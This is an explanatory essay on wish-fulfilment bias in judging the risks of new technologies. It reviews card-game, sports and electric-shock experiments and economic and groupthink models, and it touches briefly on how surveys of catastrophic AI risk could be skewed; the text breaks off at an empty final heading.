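# Wish-fulfilment bias in estimating the risks of new technologies, and whether it distorts assessments of advanced AI

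## What wish-fulfilment bias is and what would show it

Wish-fulfilment bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely than the evidence warrants because one wants it, or to underestimate the harm that would spoil it. Psychologists usually call it desirability bias or wishful thinking. People invoke it to explain why enthusiasts for a new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), play down its dangers. Some accuse those who warn of the dangers of the same bias.

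Someone who wants a technology may call it safe for reasons other than wish-fulfilment bias. Suppose a woman who drives ninety minutes to work badly wants a self-driving car. A friend asks how likely the car is to injure her in the next ten years, and she says it is very unlikely. This is wish-fulfilment bias if she believes it because she wants the car. But she may have read the crash figures first and wanted the car because of them. She may know little about how such cars fail, and be just as relaxed about a model she didn't want. She may plan to keep her hands near the wheel. Or she may be privately worried, but say "very unlikely" because her husband, who has to agree to the purchase, is in the room.

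Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define the bias as a causal effect in which preferring an outcome raises the expectation of it. For the commuter, this means that she would put the risk higher if she knew everything she knows now but did not care about the car. Nobody can observe the estimate she would make in that case. People usually observe an error or a correlation instead, and mistake it for the bias.

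A card player wants only the card that pays, but people can want many things from a new technology. Users want its benefits, such as a cure, cheap power or less time spent commuting. Researchers and engineers want the careers they trained for to continue and to have been worth the effort. Founders and shareholders want money, and many also want the status of getting there first. Almost anyone may want relief from fear, which believing the technology is safe provides at once. Wishes can also favour the opposite belief, since a person whose reputation rests on having predicted a disaster, or whose job the technology threatens, has something to gain from thinking it dangerous.

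In a card game, a wish can bias an estimate directly, because people want a card that pays and so expect it to come up. Technological risk is different because hardly anybody wants an accident. The enthusiast and the sceptic both prefer that a reactor not melt down, but they differ in how much they want the reactor. So if a wish lowers the risk estimate, it does so because a high estimate would stand in the way of something else the person wants. This effect is less direct, so evidence from card games may not apply to it.

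### Four things people confuse with it

Krizan and Windschitl distinguish the bias from four related concepts, the first of which is motivated reasoning, the broader habit of searching for and weighing evidence to reach a preferred conclusion. The evidence for that habit is strong. People who do badly on a test rate it as less valid, and people find a research claim less convincing when it implies bad news for them. Krizan and Windschitl accept this evidence but do not infer from it that people inflate their forecasts. No later result can refute a judgement about whether a test was fair, but a result can usually refute a forecast, so a forecaster who fears being wrong or badly disappointed has a reason to hold back. This argument is good for a forecast about tomorrow's football match, but it seems much weaker for a claim about what a technology will do in thirty years, because no result will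 arrive soon enough to embarrass the forecaster. Long-range risk estimates may therefore be more like judgements of a test's fairness than like short-term forecasts.

Overoptimism means expecting a better outcome than the evidence warrants, whether or not a wish is the cause. Someone who underestimates the chance of a disease may never have learned what makes people vulnerable to it. A roulette player who thinks red is due misunderstands chance, and would do so even with no money at stake. Engineers who leave out a failure mode that nobody has seen yet will underestimate the risk even if they have no stake in the result.

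The preference-expectation link is the correlation between wanting an outcome and expecting it. An early example comes from the 1932 US presidential election, in which Franklin Roosevelt beat the sitting president, Herbert Hoover. Krizan and Windschitl report Hayes's 1936 finding that 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. At most 27% of Hoover's supporters therefore expected Roosevelt to win, at least 66 percentage points below the share of Roosevelt's supporters who did.

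Causes other than wishing would also produce the gap. A voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful, for example, may like him for it and expect others to like him too. Expecting a candidate to win can also lead a voter to support him, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. And a voter in a town full of Hoover signs had some reason to expect Hoover to win, and was also more likely to support him. The election result doesn't show which cause was at work either. Roosevelt's supporters turned out to be right, but they may have reached their forecast in exactly the same way as Hoover's supporters.

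The link between wanting an outcome and expecting it is very well established. Across US presidential races between 1950 and 1982, the correlation between voting intention and predicted winner ranged from .42 to .68, and football fans and professional investment managers show the same pattern. More correlations of this kind would not show what causes the link, but asking the same people repeatedly helps somewhat. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. They found that preferences shaped later expectations, but expectations did not shape later preferences. This is evidence against a bandwagon effect, in which people come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, at least among those voters. It is weaker evidence against a separate cause of both, such as a news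 story in the second week that made voters like a candidate immediately and expect him to win a week later.

The remaining related bias is an exaggerated sense of control. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder, so she is right to expect a better result. Krizan and Windschitl cite a 1993 study by McKenna in which people thought themselves less likely than others to have a car accident as a driver, but not as a passenger. They therefore limit wish-fulfilment bias to outcomes that the person judging cannot influence. This limit is hard to apply to technology, because developers control part of the risk. A chief engineer who gives a low risk estimate because she plans to replace the valves may be right. She may also be overrating her team's abilities or believing what she wants to be true, and the estimate alone doesn't show which.

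### "It will happen to others, not to me"

Much of the popular belief that people are generally optimistic about risk rests on a different kind of comparison. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones. Psychologists call this pattern comparative optimism. It looks like a collective error because the members of a group cannot, on average, be safer than the group's average.

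It can arise without any wish, and even without any error. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ask the reader to imagine people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in the UK will get lung cancer. Those 6% circle +3, "much greater chance than the average person's", on the usual scale from −3 to +3. The other 94% know they are safe and circle a modest −1. The average answer is then

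0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

and a researcher would score the group as optimistic, though every member answered correctly. For the answers to cancel out, the unlucky few would have to circle a number more than fifteen times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples make it worse, since they tend to contain too few of the unlucky.

If this arithmetic is the cause, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will never experience those either. If wishing is the cause, they should look optimistic. Harris and colleagues asked 102 students at Cardiff University to compare their own chances of experiencing 40 events with the average, choosing good events that were rarer than Weinstein's. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students rated themselves less likely than average to experience both the bad events (−0.32) and the good ones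 (−0.46). The perceived frequency of the events accounted for 58% of the variation between them, while desirability explained none of it on its own. In two later experiments, Harris and colleagues found the opposite of wish-fulfilment bias, a severity effect, in which people judge a bad outcome more probable because it would be worse.

By contrast, *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* reports a desirability bias that survived controls for how frequent and how controllable the events were, though the study had no neutral events to compare with the good and bad ones. The artefact is still a danger for surveys about technology. Suppose a pollster asks workers whether their own job is safer from automation than the average job. If a few very exposed occupations raise the average risk, most workers can correctly say yes.

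### Will it happen, how likely is it, and how risky is it?

Whether a question asks for a prediction or a probability can also affect the answer. In an outcome prediction, people state whether an event will happen. In a likelihood judgment, they estimate how probable it is, in numbers or on a scale. People's predictions do not always match their probability estimates. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, cite research on petroleum exploration in which many industry experts predicted success for wells to which they gave less than a 30% chance.

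Their explanation is that people hear a request for a prediction as a request for a hunch. They had 101 people imagine a coworker asking about a close football game, either "which team will win?" or "which team is more likely to win?", and rate whether the coworker wanted an assessment or a hunch, on a scale from 1 (assessment) to 5 (hunch). The first question averaged 3.34 and the second 2.88. The difference is modest, but hope and loyalty can influence a hunch more than an assessment. The explanation also fits Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis, which found that in games of chance wishes affected people's predictions but not their likelihood judgments. An engineer who says "this will be safe" may therefore still have a realistic view of the odds.

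"Risk" is ambiguous too. It can mean the probability of a stated harm, such as a serious accident at a given plant within twenty years. It can also mean an overall rating, as when a survey asks people to rate how risky nuclear power is from 1 to 7 and each respondent decides how much weight to give to probability and to severity. People can be more optimistic about one than the other. The COVID-19 survey in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* asked more than 8,600 people about both. The average answer was 0.80 standard deviations on the optimistic side for the chance of infection but only 0.35 for how severe the illness would be, and respondents thought infection was much more controllable than severity. A single question about "your risk from COVID" would have combined the two answers. An overall rating may also reflect how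 much the respondent likes the technology. Psychologists study this possibility as the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from one overall feeling about it.

### Three tests for the evidence

A test for wish-fulfilment bias should vary desire independently of knowledge, and the surest way to do that is to assign at random what each person wants. Park and colleagues flipped a coin to assign each student a basketball team, promised a candy bar if that team won, and showed everyone the same footage. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (2026), Strueder, Park and colleagues asked 147 people to predict the colour of a square drawn at random from a two-colour grid. They varied separately which colour was desirable and how much of the grid it filled. There are fewer such experiments than the bias's fame suggests. Krizan and Windschitl's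 search found 17 reports that met their criteria.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't randomly assign how much people care about a technology, so they have to compare people who already differ. A selection effect may then explain differences in their risk estimates, since people who thought reactors were safe were more likely to become nuclear engineers. Statistical controls are of limited help. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) points out that researchers must control for what people know as well as how much. For example, two engineers with identical qualifications may have read different accident reports.

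Some risk estimates can be checked against a known probability or a record of past outcomes. If thirty cards in a deck of a hundred are marked, the chance of drawing a marked card is 30%. Car crashes have a long record, while a new kind of reactor has almost none. Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale, has no observed frequency. A randomised experiment can partly do without such a check. If chance alone decides who stands to gain, a difference between the groups' estimates shows that the prospect of gain affected judgment, whatever the true risk is. Where people have sorted themselves into camps, a gap between the camps' estimates does not show which camp is wrong, and both could be.

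**How can researchers tell sincere beliefs from strategic statements?** The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that players in the early card experiments might just be voicing a hope, since nothing required them to separate their hopes from their expectations. Researchers usually address this by rewarding accurate predictions. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people the past prices of a financial asset and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. Some also received an award that grew with the later price, and others an award that shrank with it. A cautious person in the first group would predict a lower price than they expected, so that they would earn the accuracy bonus if their award turned out to be small. That group still predicted higher prices than the second group, and larger accuracy payments did not reduce the effect.

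Outside the laboratory, people have more reasons to say things they do not quite believe. Some forecast success to look good, and some competitors understate their chances to make an opponent complacent. A company may call its product safe to reassure customers, or powerful and dangerous to impress investors. An engineer may quote the high end of her range of risk estimates out of caution, because a missed fault would do far more harm than a false alarm. Bonuses for accuracy do little to correct these distortions when the forecast concerns a catastrophe such as human extinction, because a forecaster who predicted it correctly would not be alive to receive the bonus. Researchers must then rely on indirect checks, such as whether people give the same estimate anonymously as they do in public, and whether they act on it when doing so requires a substantial sacrifice.

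## Theories of why wanting a technology could lower the risk people see in it

A commuter who wants a self-driving car can't simply decide to believe it is safe, so if wanting the car lowers her estimate of its dangers, it must do so indirectly. Psychologists have mostly looked for an explanation in how people gather and judge evidence, while economists have asked what a person gains from holding a belief. The two approaches disagree about whether people become more accurate when more is at stake, an important question for dangerous technologies.

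### Building a case for the wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they succeed. The wish affects how they build the case. For example, a commuter who wants self-driving cars to be safe remembers the friend whose car braked for a cyclist before the one whose car stopped dead on a motorway. She chooses a favourable measure, such as deaths per mile instead of software faults per mile. She looks harder for flaws in a worrying study than in a reassuring one. This feels to her like ordinary thinking, and she doesn't notice that the opposite wish would have led her to different facts.

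There is some evidence for each step. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives. In another experiment, people judged whether the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness had reported. People usually ignore how common green cabs are when they answer this, but those who had to answer as the green cab company's lawyer took it into account. The design can't rule out that they were just thinking harder. When supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies of whether it deters crime, each side found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted its view.

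In the experiment closest to technological risk, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably had the same background beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. It also made no difference among women when the article described the danger as minor. The comparison with men makes this better evidence than an older finding that smokers doubted the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, since smokers may have thought cigarettes fairly safe before they read it.

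People can't argue themselves into believing anything they like. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion still described themselves as more extraverted than introverts did. Readers of the capital punishment studies moved towards the conclusion of the first study they read, whichever side it favoured, until the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms. Kunda's account therefore predicts more bias where there is more to argue about. A new technology with many theoretical arguments and no accident record leaves plenty to argue about, as much for people who want it to be dangerous as for people who want the technology.

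It also predicts that ability does little to protect people from this bias, because clever people find justifications more easily. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, cite consistent findings from studies by Kahan and colleagues. People who did best on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were less likely than others to rationalise on neutral questions, but more likely to do so on climate change and gun control. Kunda suspected that high stakes could have a similar effect, since people who would face serious consequences for being wrong might put more effort into justifying the belief they want.

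### Belief as a source of comfort

Economists usually expect the opposite, because they assume people are less likely to hold a comforting belief when being wrong would harm them more. In an early model by George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), summarised in Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), workers choose an industry with a realistic view of its hazards. They foresee that once they are in the job they will play down the hazards to avoid living in fear, and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. Yang (2025) extends the idea to decisions in general. A person acts, adopts a belief that quiets their doubts about the action, and then acts again on that belief. In these models, people lower their estimate of the risk after they commit, not before.

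A simplified formula shows the trade-off. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. A person holds the belief q, a probability of harm, that makes the following as large as possible:

−sLq − (k/2)(q − p)²

Here p is the probability that the evidence supports, L is the size of the harm, s is the weight of dread, meaning how much the prospect of the harm hurts now, and k is the private cost of error. The first term is the dread, which grows with q. The second is the cost of being wrong, which grows with the square of the distance between q and p. Setting the derivative, −sL − k(q − p), to zero gives

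q = p − sL/k

With p = 0.10, s = 0.2, L = 10 and k = 50, the shift sL/k is 0.04, so the person believes the risk is 6% when the evidence supports 10%.

Because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error, a little optimism is nearly always worthwhile. Moving from 10% to 9% reduces dread by 0.02 and adds only 0.0025 to the penalty. Moving from 6% to 5% would reduce dread by another 0.02 but add 0.0225 to the penalty, so the person stops at 6%. Brunnermeier and Parker derive the same pattern in a much more general model. They think of the process as unconscious, and suggest that people start with an optimistic view and then correct it with as much thought as the stakes justify.

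This formula includes dread of the harm but leaves out desire for the technology. Under it, a villager who lives beside a reactor and gets nothing from it has as much reason to play down the danger as the reactor's owner. To add desire, suppose the person also looks forward to a benefit B that arrives only if the harm does not. Anticipation then contributes s[B(1 − q) − Lq], so q = p − s(L + B)/k. With B = 5, the estimate falls from 6% to 4%. If the owner and the villager knew the same things and feared the accident equally, the gap between their estimates would be the effect of wanting the reactor.

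Bénabou and Tirole add that people have a practical motive for confidence, apart from comfort. Confidence helps them persevere, and they are better at convincing others when they believe what they say. A founder who sincerely believes a reactor is safe may find it easier to raise money. If persuasion is the main motive, the bias should be strongest in people whose job is to persuade others, even if they feel no dread.

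Evidence from hazardous jobs rules out the crudest version of these models, in which workers stop seeing the danger. According to Econlib's *Job Safety*, US workers earned about $120 billion in extra pay for risking injury in 1990, and in a survey of 496 workers, more people called their job dangerous where injury rates were higher. Both facts are consistent with Akerlof and Dickens's model. Its workers are realistic when they choose the job, so they can demand extra pay before they start to play down the hazard. In the formula, the believed risk q also rises point for point with the actual risk p. Workers facing a 10% risk believe it is 6%, and workers facing a 20% risk believe it is 16%, so they rank the jobs correctly while all of them underestimate the danger.

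Experiments can test two further implications of the formula. First, raising k, for instance by paying people for accuracy, should shrink the bias, whereas Kunda suspected this might increase it. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this family of models with electric shocks and money losses. Second, if k stays fixed, people should think worse harms less likely, which is the reverse of the severity effect. Doubling L to 20, for example, lowers the estimate to 2%. This prediction is less clear for a private danger, because a mistake about a deadly machine does more harm than a mistake about a harmless one, so k rises along with L.

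### Risks that everyone shares

A worker who wrongly thinks a saw is safe may take off the guard and lose a hand, but a citizen who wrongly thinks a national reactor programme is safe loses almost nothing by her mistake, because her belief has almost no effect on whether the programme goes ahead. If there is an accident, she suffers as much as a neighbour who expected it. The harm L is enormous, but k includes only the part that her own mistake causes. Suppose k would be 50 if her belief decided whether the programme went ahead, and the chance that it does is one in a million. On average, k is then 0.00005. With the other numbers as before, any k of 20 or less brings her estimate to zero.

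Economists often make this argument about voting, where one person's mistaken opinion hardly ever changes the result. Bénabou and Tirole think the argument is overstated, because a voter's political convictions also signal to others and to herself what kind of person she is. A professional reputation can have a similar effect, but mainly where events will soon test the claim.

Taken literally, the formula predicts that people won't worry at all about disasters they can't prevent, but many people fear nuclear war. Kunda's account suggests that this is because people still need reasons to believe they are safe, even when a mistaken belief would make little difference to what happens to them, and sometimes they can't find any. A low k also removes a restraint on pessimism, because someone who wins the respect of friends by predicting catastrophe loses as little by exaggerating the risk as an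 optimist loses by denying it. The argument from shared risk therefore gives good grounds to expect errors, but their direction depends on what each person wants to believe.

### Can a wishful thinker follow Bayes' rule?

Wishful thinking can be consistent with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The rule specifies how to revise a starting estimate, called a prior, but not what that estimate should be, and Brunnermeier and Parker present their model as a theory of which priors people hold. Suppose an optimist's prior is equivalent to having seen one accident in 50 trials (2%), and a neutral observer's is equivalent to five in 50 (10%). Both then see a record of 450 trials with 45 accidents. The optimist's estimate rises to 46 in 500, or 9.2%, and the neutral observer's stays at 10%, or 50 in 500. Both have followed the rule, and the gap between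 their estimates has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 0.8. Without a record, the gap would have stayed at 8 points.

*Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* reports that, in a simple learning task, optimistic people overestimated the chance of a reward when they were uncertain about it, and that the bias disappeared as the uncertainty fell. The bias affected their estimates of rewards but not of losses, so the result is weak support for a theory about risk.

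Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that wanting a technology affects the evidence people use rather than their prior. *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (Borghi and Shankar, 2025) describes this account as one in which people treat affective prediction errors, the differences between how they expected to feel and how they do feel, as hidden information. Suppose the commuter starts with a 10% estimate of harm and feels unexpectedly good about the car. If she thinks that feeling is twice as likely with a safe car as with a dangerous one, Bayes' rule moves her odds of harm from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. Melnikoff and Strohminger report five experiments in support of their account. Borghi and Shankar fully reproduced the results of the first two after rewriting some of the analysis code, but they found no data for the fourth.

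If this account is right, urging the commuter to reason more carefully won't help, because her reasoning is already sound. Someone would have to convince her that her good mood isn't evidence about the brakes. The bias still leads to errors, though. When an experimenter assigns a wish by coin toss, the feeling that comes with it can't be evidence about the world, so it shouldn't change the estimate.

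Bénabou and Tirole discuss another complication, which is that people may know they dismiss bad news. Take an engineer whose safety tests go well 90% of the time and who always attributes bad results to "instrument error". If she knows she does this, she learns nothing from remembering a good result, and she stays 90% confident whatever happened. She is far too confident after a bad test and slightly too doubtful after a good one, but on average she is right. Anyone who compared her average estimate with the record would find no bias, because the bias shows only in how little she reacts to bad news.

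### When denial spreads through an organisation

Engineers rarely judge a risk alone, and their colleagues' beliefs can change how large the risk is. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group of people who work on one project and all see the same news about it. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away feels better for a while but leads to a worse decision. Nobody has private information, so members can't infer from a colleague's optimism that the colleague knows something they don't.

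Denial spreads among colleagues when each person's denial makes the others' prospects worse. At a drug company whose data suggest that its main product damages the heart, every colleague who keeps selling the drug adds to the eventual lawsuits. For an employee with her pension in company shares, the truth gets worse as more colleagues ignore it, and she is more tempted to ignore it herself. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial limits itself when it helps others. If a charity's fundraising drive is going badly but every extra hour of work still brings in some money, enthusiasts who ignore the bad news improve the outlook for the rest, who then find it easier to face the facts.

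The model gives an exact condition. Let g be the probability of good news, V the project's value after good news, D the loss from carrying on after bad news, and w the share of each member's payoff that depends on what the others do. If

(1 − g)(V + D) < wD

then, for some range of sensitivity to dread, the same group can settle either into facing bad news together or into denying it together. Let V and D both be 10. If good news has a probability of 0.9, the left side is 2 and the condition holds whenever w is above 0.2. If good news has a probability of only 0.5, the left side is 10, and w would have to be above 1, which is impossible. Bad news therefore has to be rare. Bénabou concludes that the enterprises most prone to collective denial are those with new and complex technologies that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster, especially if the staff can't easily leave. People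 who would face the facts if they worked alone may all deny them when they work together.

Beliefs also spread mostly from managers to workers, because a manager's denial can lead to workers losing their jobs, while a worker's misplaced optimism does the manager little harm. Theories about individuals don't predict this. If Bénabou is right, a new chief executive could change how safe engineers think a reactor is, even without new measurements.

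The model's mathematics is better developed than the evidence for it. When Bénabou wrote, no formal study had examined motivated belief across a whole firm, and the article relies on official inquiries into disasters such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. It also cites a more convincing study of the US housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, which suggests that they believed what their firms were saying. But people who were already confident about house prices may have gone to work in securitisation.

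### People who think it safe take the job

This last possibility is a selection effect, and it can make a group look biased though no member's belief ever changed. Suppose 1,000 engineering graduates read the same reports on a new type of reactor. Half of them put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, and half at 10%. Reactor companies hire 40% of the first half, which is 200 people, and 10% of the second half, which is 50 people. The average estimate inside the industry is then

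(200 × 2% + 50 × 10%) / 250 = 3.6%

while the 750 graduates who went elsewhere average 6.8%. A survey would show that people with a stake in reactors see about half as much risk in them, and it would be tempting to blame the stake.

The gap can still mislead anyone who consults only one group. If the evidence warrants the average of all the graduates, 6%, then the industry's average is too low and the outsiders' is too high, so a regulator who consulted only the industry's engineers would get an underestimate. Warnings can also come from a selected group, since people who think a technology is dangerous are more likely to join an organisation that campaigns against it. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem.

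Employers may strengthen the effect. Bénabou cites a model by Van den Steen (2005) in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, partly because people who agree are easier to coordinate. A company could become uniformly optimistic this way even if no one changed their mind.

Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the same graduates before they apply for jobs and again some years later. If selection alone explains the gap in risk estimates between those who join the industry and those who don't, the gap will be there at the start and won't grow. If Akerlof and Dickens are right, estimates will fall once people have taken the job. In Bénabou's model the change depends on the employer, so an optimist who joins a realistic firm should become more worried. A fall after hiring wouldn't by itself show bias, because engineers may learn reassuring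 facts that outsiders don't have. Nor would a gap at the start rule out wish-fulfilment bias, since graduates who join because they think reactors are safe soon have salaries, shares and friends that give them a reason to keep thinking so.

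## Experiments on whether wishes change probability estimates

Most of the evidence that wishes cause optimism comes from small games in which an experimenter gives people a reason to hope for or dread an outcome.

### Drawing a card that pays

In one experimental design, the experimenter tells a player that a pack of ten cards contains one picture card and that she will gain a point if she draws it. Before she draws, the experimenter asks whether she really expects to get the picture. She then draws from a second pack with the same make-up, after being told that she will lose a point if she draws the picture and being asked the same question. The procedure is repeated with packs in which three, five, seven and nine of the ten cards are pictures. Both packs in a pair offer the same chance of a picture, so if a player expects one more often when it gains her a point, the stakes have affected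 her answer.

In a 1951 experiment described in Krizan and Windschitl's review, Marks asked children to predict whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin found a smaller effect among undergraduates in 1953. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when drawing it was good for them and 48% when it was bad. Players who choose their own card may feel that they can influence the draw, so in 1995 Budescu and Bruderman chose the card for some players. This made no difference in two of three experiments.

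Krizan and Windschitl combined the later results, leaving out Marks's because her effect was so much larger than the rest and only she had tested children. Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds ratio for outcome predictions was 2.26. At that ratio, if 40% of players predict a marked card when drawing one means a loss, about 60% predict it when drawing one means a gain. Paying people to be accurate, or urging them to be, made little difference (2.09 with such incentives, 2.31 without). The effect looked largest, at 4.26, when exactly half the cards were marked, though the differences between packs could be chance. Neither prediction is a mistake with a half-and-half pack, so a player who has to choose may as well predict the outcome she wants.

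For likelihood judgments in the same sort of game, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples totalling 286 people. If players' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the wish raises the average estimate by 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 points of pessimism to 1.8 points of optimism. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and half of the studies showed an effect towards pessimism. In one that showed the opposite effect, the prize was a hamburger, and hungry players were more confident of drawing the winning card than players who had eaten.

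Outside games of chance, Krizan and Windschitl found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations on likelihood judgments, from five samples with 409 people. On the same assumption, that is 3 percentage points. An effect of this size means that someone who wants an outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The studies behind this average vary. People whom Price assigned to a darts team rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects such as fast food and too pessimistic on hard ones such as baroque music, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

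### Why estimates move less than predictions

Wishes don't affect likelihood judgments in card games, but that may be only because players who know what proportion of the cards are marked can give that proportion as their answer. If so, the result tells us little about new technologies, whose risks have no known probability. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports four experiments in which the probability was harder to work out. Participants saw a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the probability of drawing one of the colours. They did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money, and in two of the experiments there was a weak effect in the opposite direction.

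Bar-Hillel and Budescu also tried more lifelike questions. Imagining that they held shares in one of two firms competing for a contract did not affect people's estimates of which firm would win it. Offering people a ticket for a $75 lottery if one side in a story came out ahead did raise their estimates for that side. The same offer had no effect when the ticket depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved in a week. In that case, however, the researchers had also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and some participants' comments suggested that this had kept them careful.

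*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2009) proposed a biased-guessing account of the gap. On this account, people are often realistic about how likely something is, but when they must pick one outcome and the choice feels arbitrary, they guess the one they would like. The same researchers tested this with trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes a louder noise, and paid people if one particular answer turned out to be correct. The money affected answers only on questions so hard that people could see no difference in the evidence for the two options.

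The account implies that luck should increase the bias, because luck makes any prediction more of a guess. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* by racing toy cars down a ramp. They randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or a yellow team, let them handle each pair of cars, and gave them points towards a snack whenever their team's car won. When the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 75% of the time if yellow was their team and 43% if it wasn't. When the blue car looked clearly faster, the figures were 10% and 2%. Half the races ran on smooth tracks and half over a board full of posts and bumps, where the slower car won far more often. The students noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on their bias, even when the researchers added more obstacles in a later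 experiment. Luck did increase the bias slightly in a different game, with robots and coloured grids. Evenly balanced evidence therefore seems to increase the bias more than luck does, so the account is at best half right.

Park and colleagues found that a small change of wording reduced the bias. In their basketball experiment, the video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and was one point behind. They asked 269 students either which team would win or which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent and offered the same two answers, but 75% of students asked the first question named their own team, compared with 49% of those asked the second.

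An experiment using an obstacle race between two athletes, Hobie and Cody, gave a less clear result. Hobie led throughout. Of the students assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% called him the more likely winner. Among students assigned to Hobie, 15% thought Cody the more likely winner, so being on Cody's side changed likelihood judgments by 29 points. The same comparison in the basketball experiment gives a gap of less than 2 points. Higher stakes may explain the larger gap in the race experiment. The basketball fans only missed a candy bar if their team lost, but students whose athlete lost the race had to write about a defeat or missed opportunity of their own.

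### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann and colleagues tested the effect of threats directly, in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, at a laboratory in Amsterdam, the researchers adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each of the 60 participants rated it 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped pattern then flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, tilted to the left or the right. In some blocks of trials, a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds and a right tilt meant no shock. In other blocks, this was reversed. Participants said which way the pattern had tilted and how sure they were, and could earn up to €20 for accuracy. Their answers had no effect on the shock.

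Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% when it was dangerous. Each tilt served as both the safe and the dangerous pattern for every participant, so a habit of answering "left" cannot explain the difference. Their confidence ratings put the average chance that they had just seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. This is better evidence than anything from the card games that a wish can alter a probability estimate even when people are paid to be accurate, but the estimate shifted by less than 1.5 percentage points.

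The next three experiments ran online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns was 16.5 percentage points with a single striped pattern, 4.3 when people had to combine eight patterns, and 8.5 when they judged whether a field of 100 dots was mostly red or mostly blue. Across all four experiments, people correctly identified 78% of the safe patterns and 70% of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying these effect sizes elsewhere because they varied so much between tasks. Most people leaned towards the safe answer, but some leaned towards the dangerous one, and a person's bias in one half of the trials predicted their bias in the other half fairly well.

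Ambiguity increased the bias in all four experiments. With the shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy or medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest.

Paying people more for accuracy reduced the bias only when they had time to check the evidence. Economic models of comforting beliefs predict that people will deceive themselves less when mistakes have worse consequences, yet in the first three experiments even a bonus 200 times larger did not reduce the bias. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but were no more accurate, presumably because they couldn't look again at a pattern that had vanished. In a later experiment, the dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so anyone willing to count them could find the right answer. The larger bonus reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time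 and showed hardly any bias. The bonus seems to have worked by getting people to collect better evidence, and there is no sign that they weighed the consequences of deceiving themselves.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Engelmann and colleagues gave 300 people £16, from which they lost 50p every time one of the two patterns appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p every time. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed the usual bias, of about 14 points. In the second group the bias slightly reversed, and people were about 5 points worse at recognising the pattern that paid. This group also reported less anxiety, which fits the idea that wishful thinking relieves fear. They may also have been hedging, since someone who answers "no gain" collects the accuracy bonus if there is no gain, which softens the disappointment. It would fit with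 hedging that the reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who said they liked taking risks.

If fear matters this much, it may explain why experiments with prizes have given conflicting results. Mayraz found wishful forecasts in an experiment with asset prices, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found pessimism when they revisited it in 2022. Fear can't be the whole explanation, though, because the students with the toy cars still favoured their own team when they had only a snack to gain.

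### Lower standards or slanted evidence?

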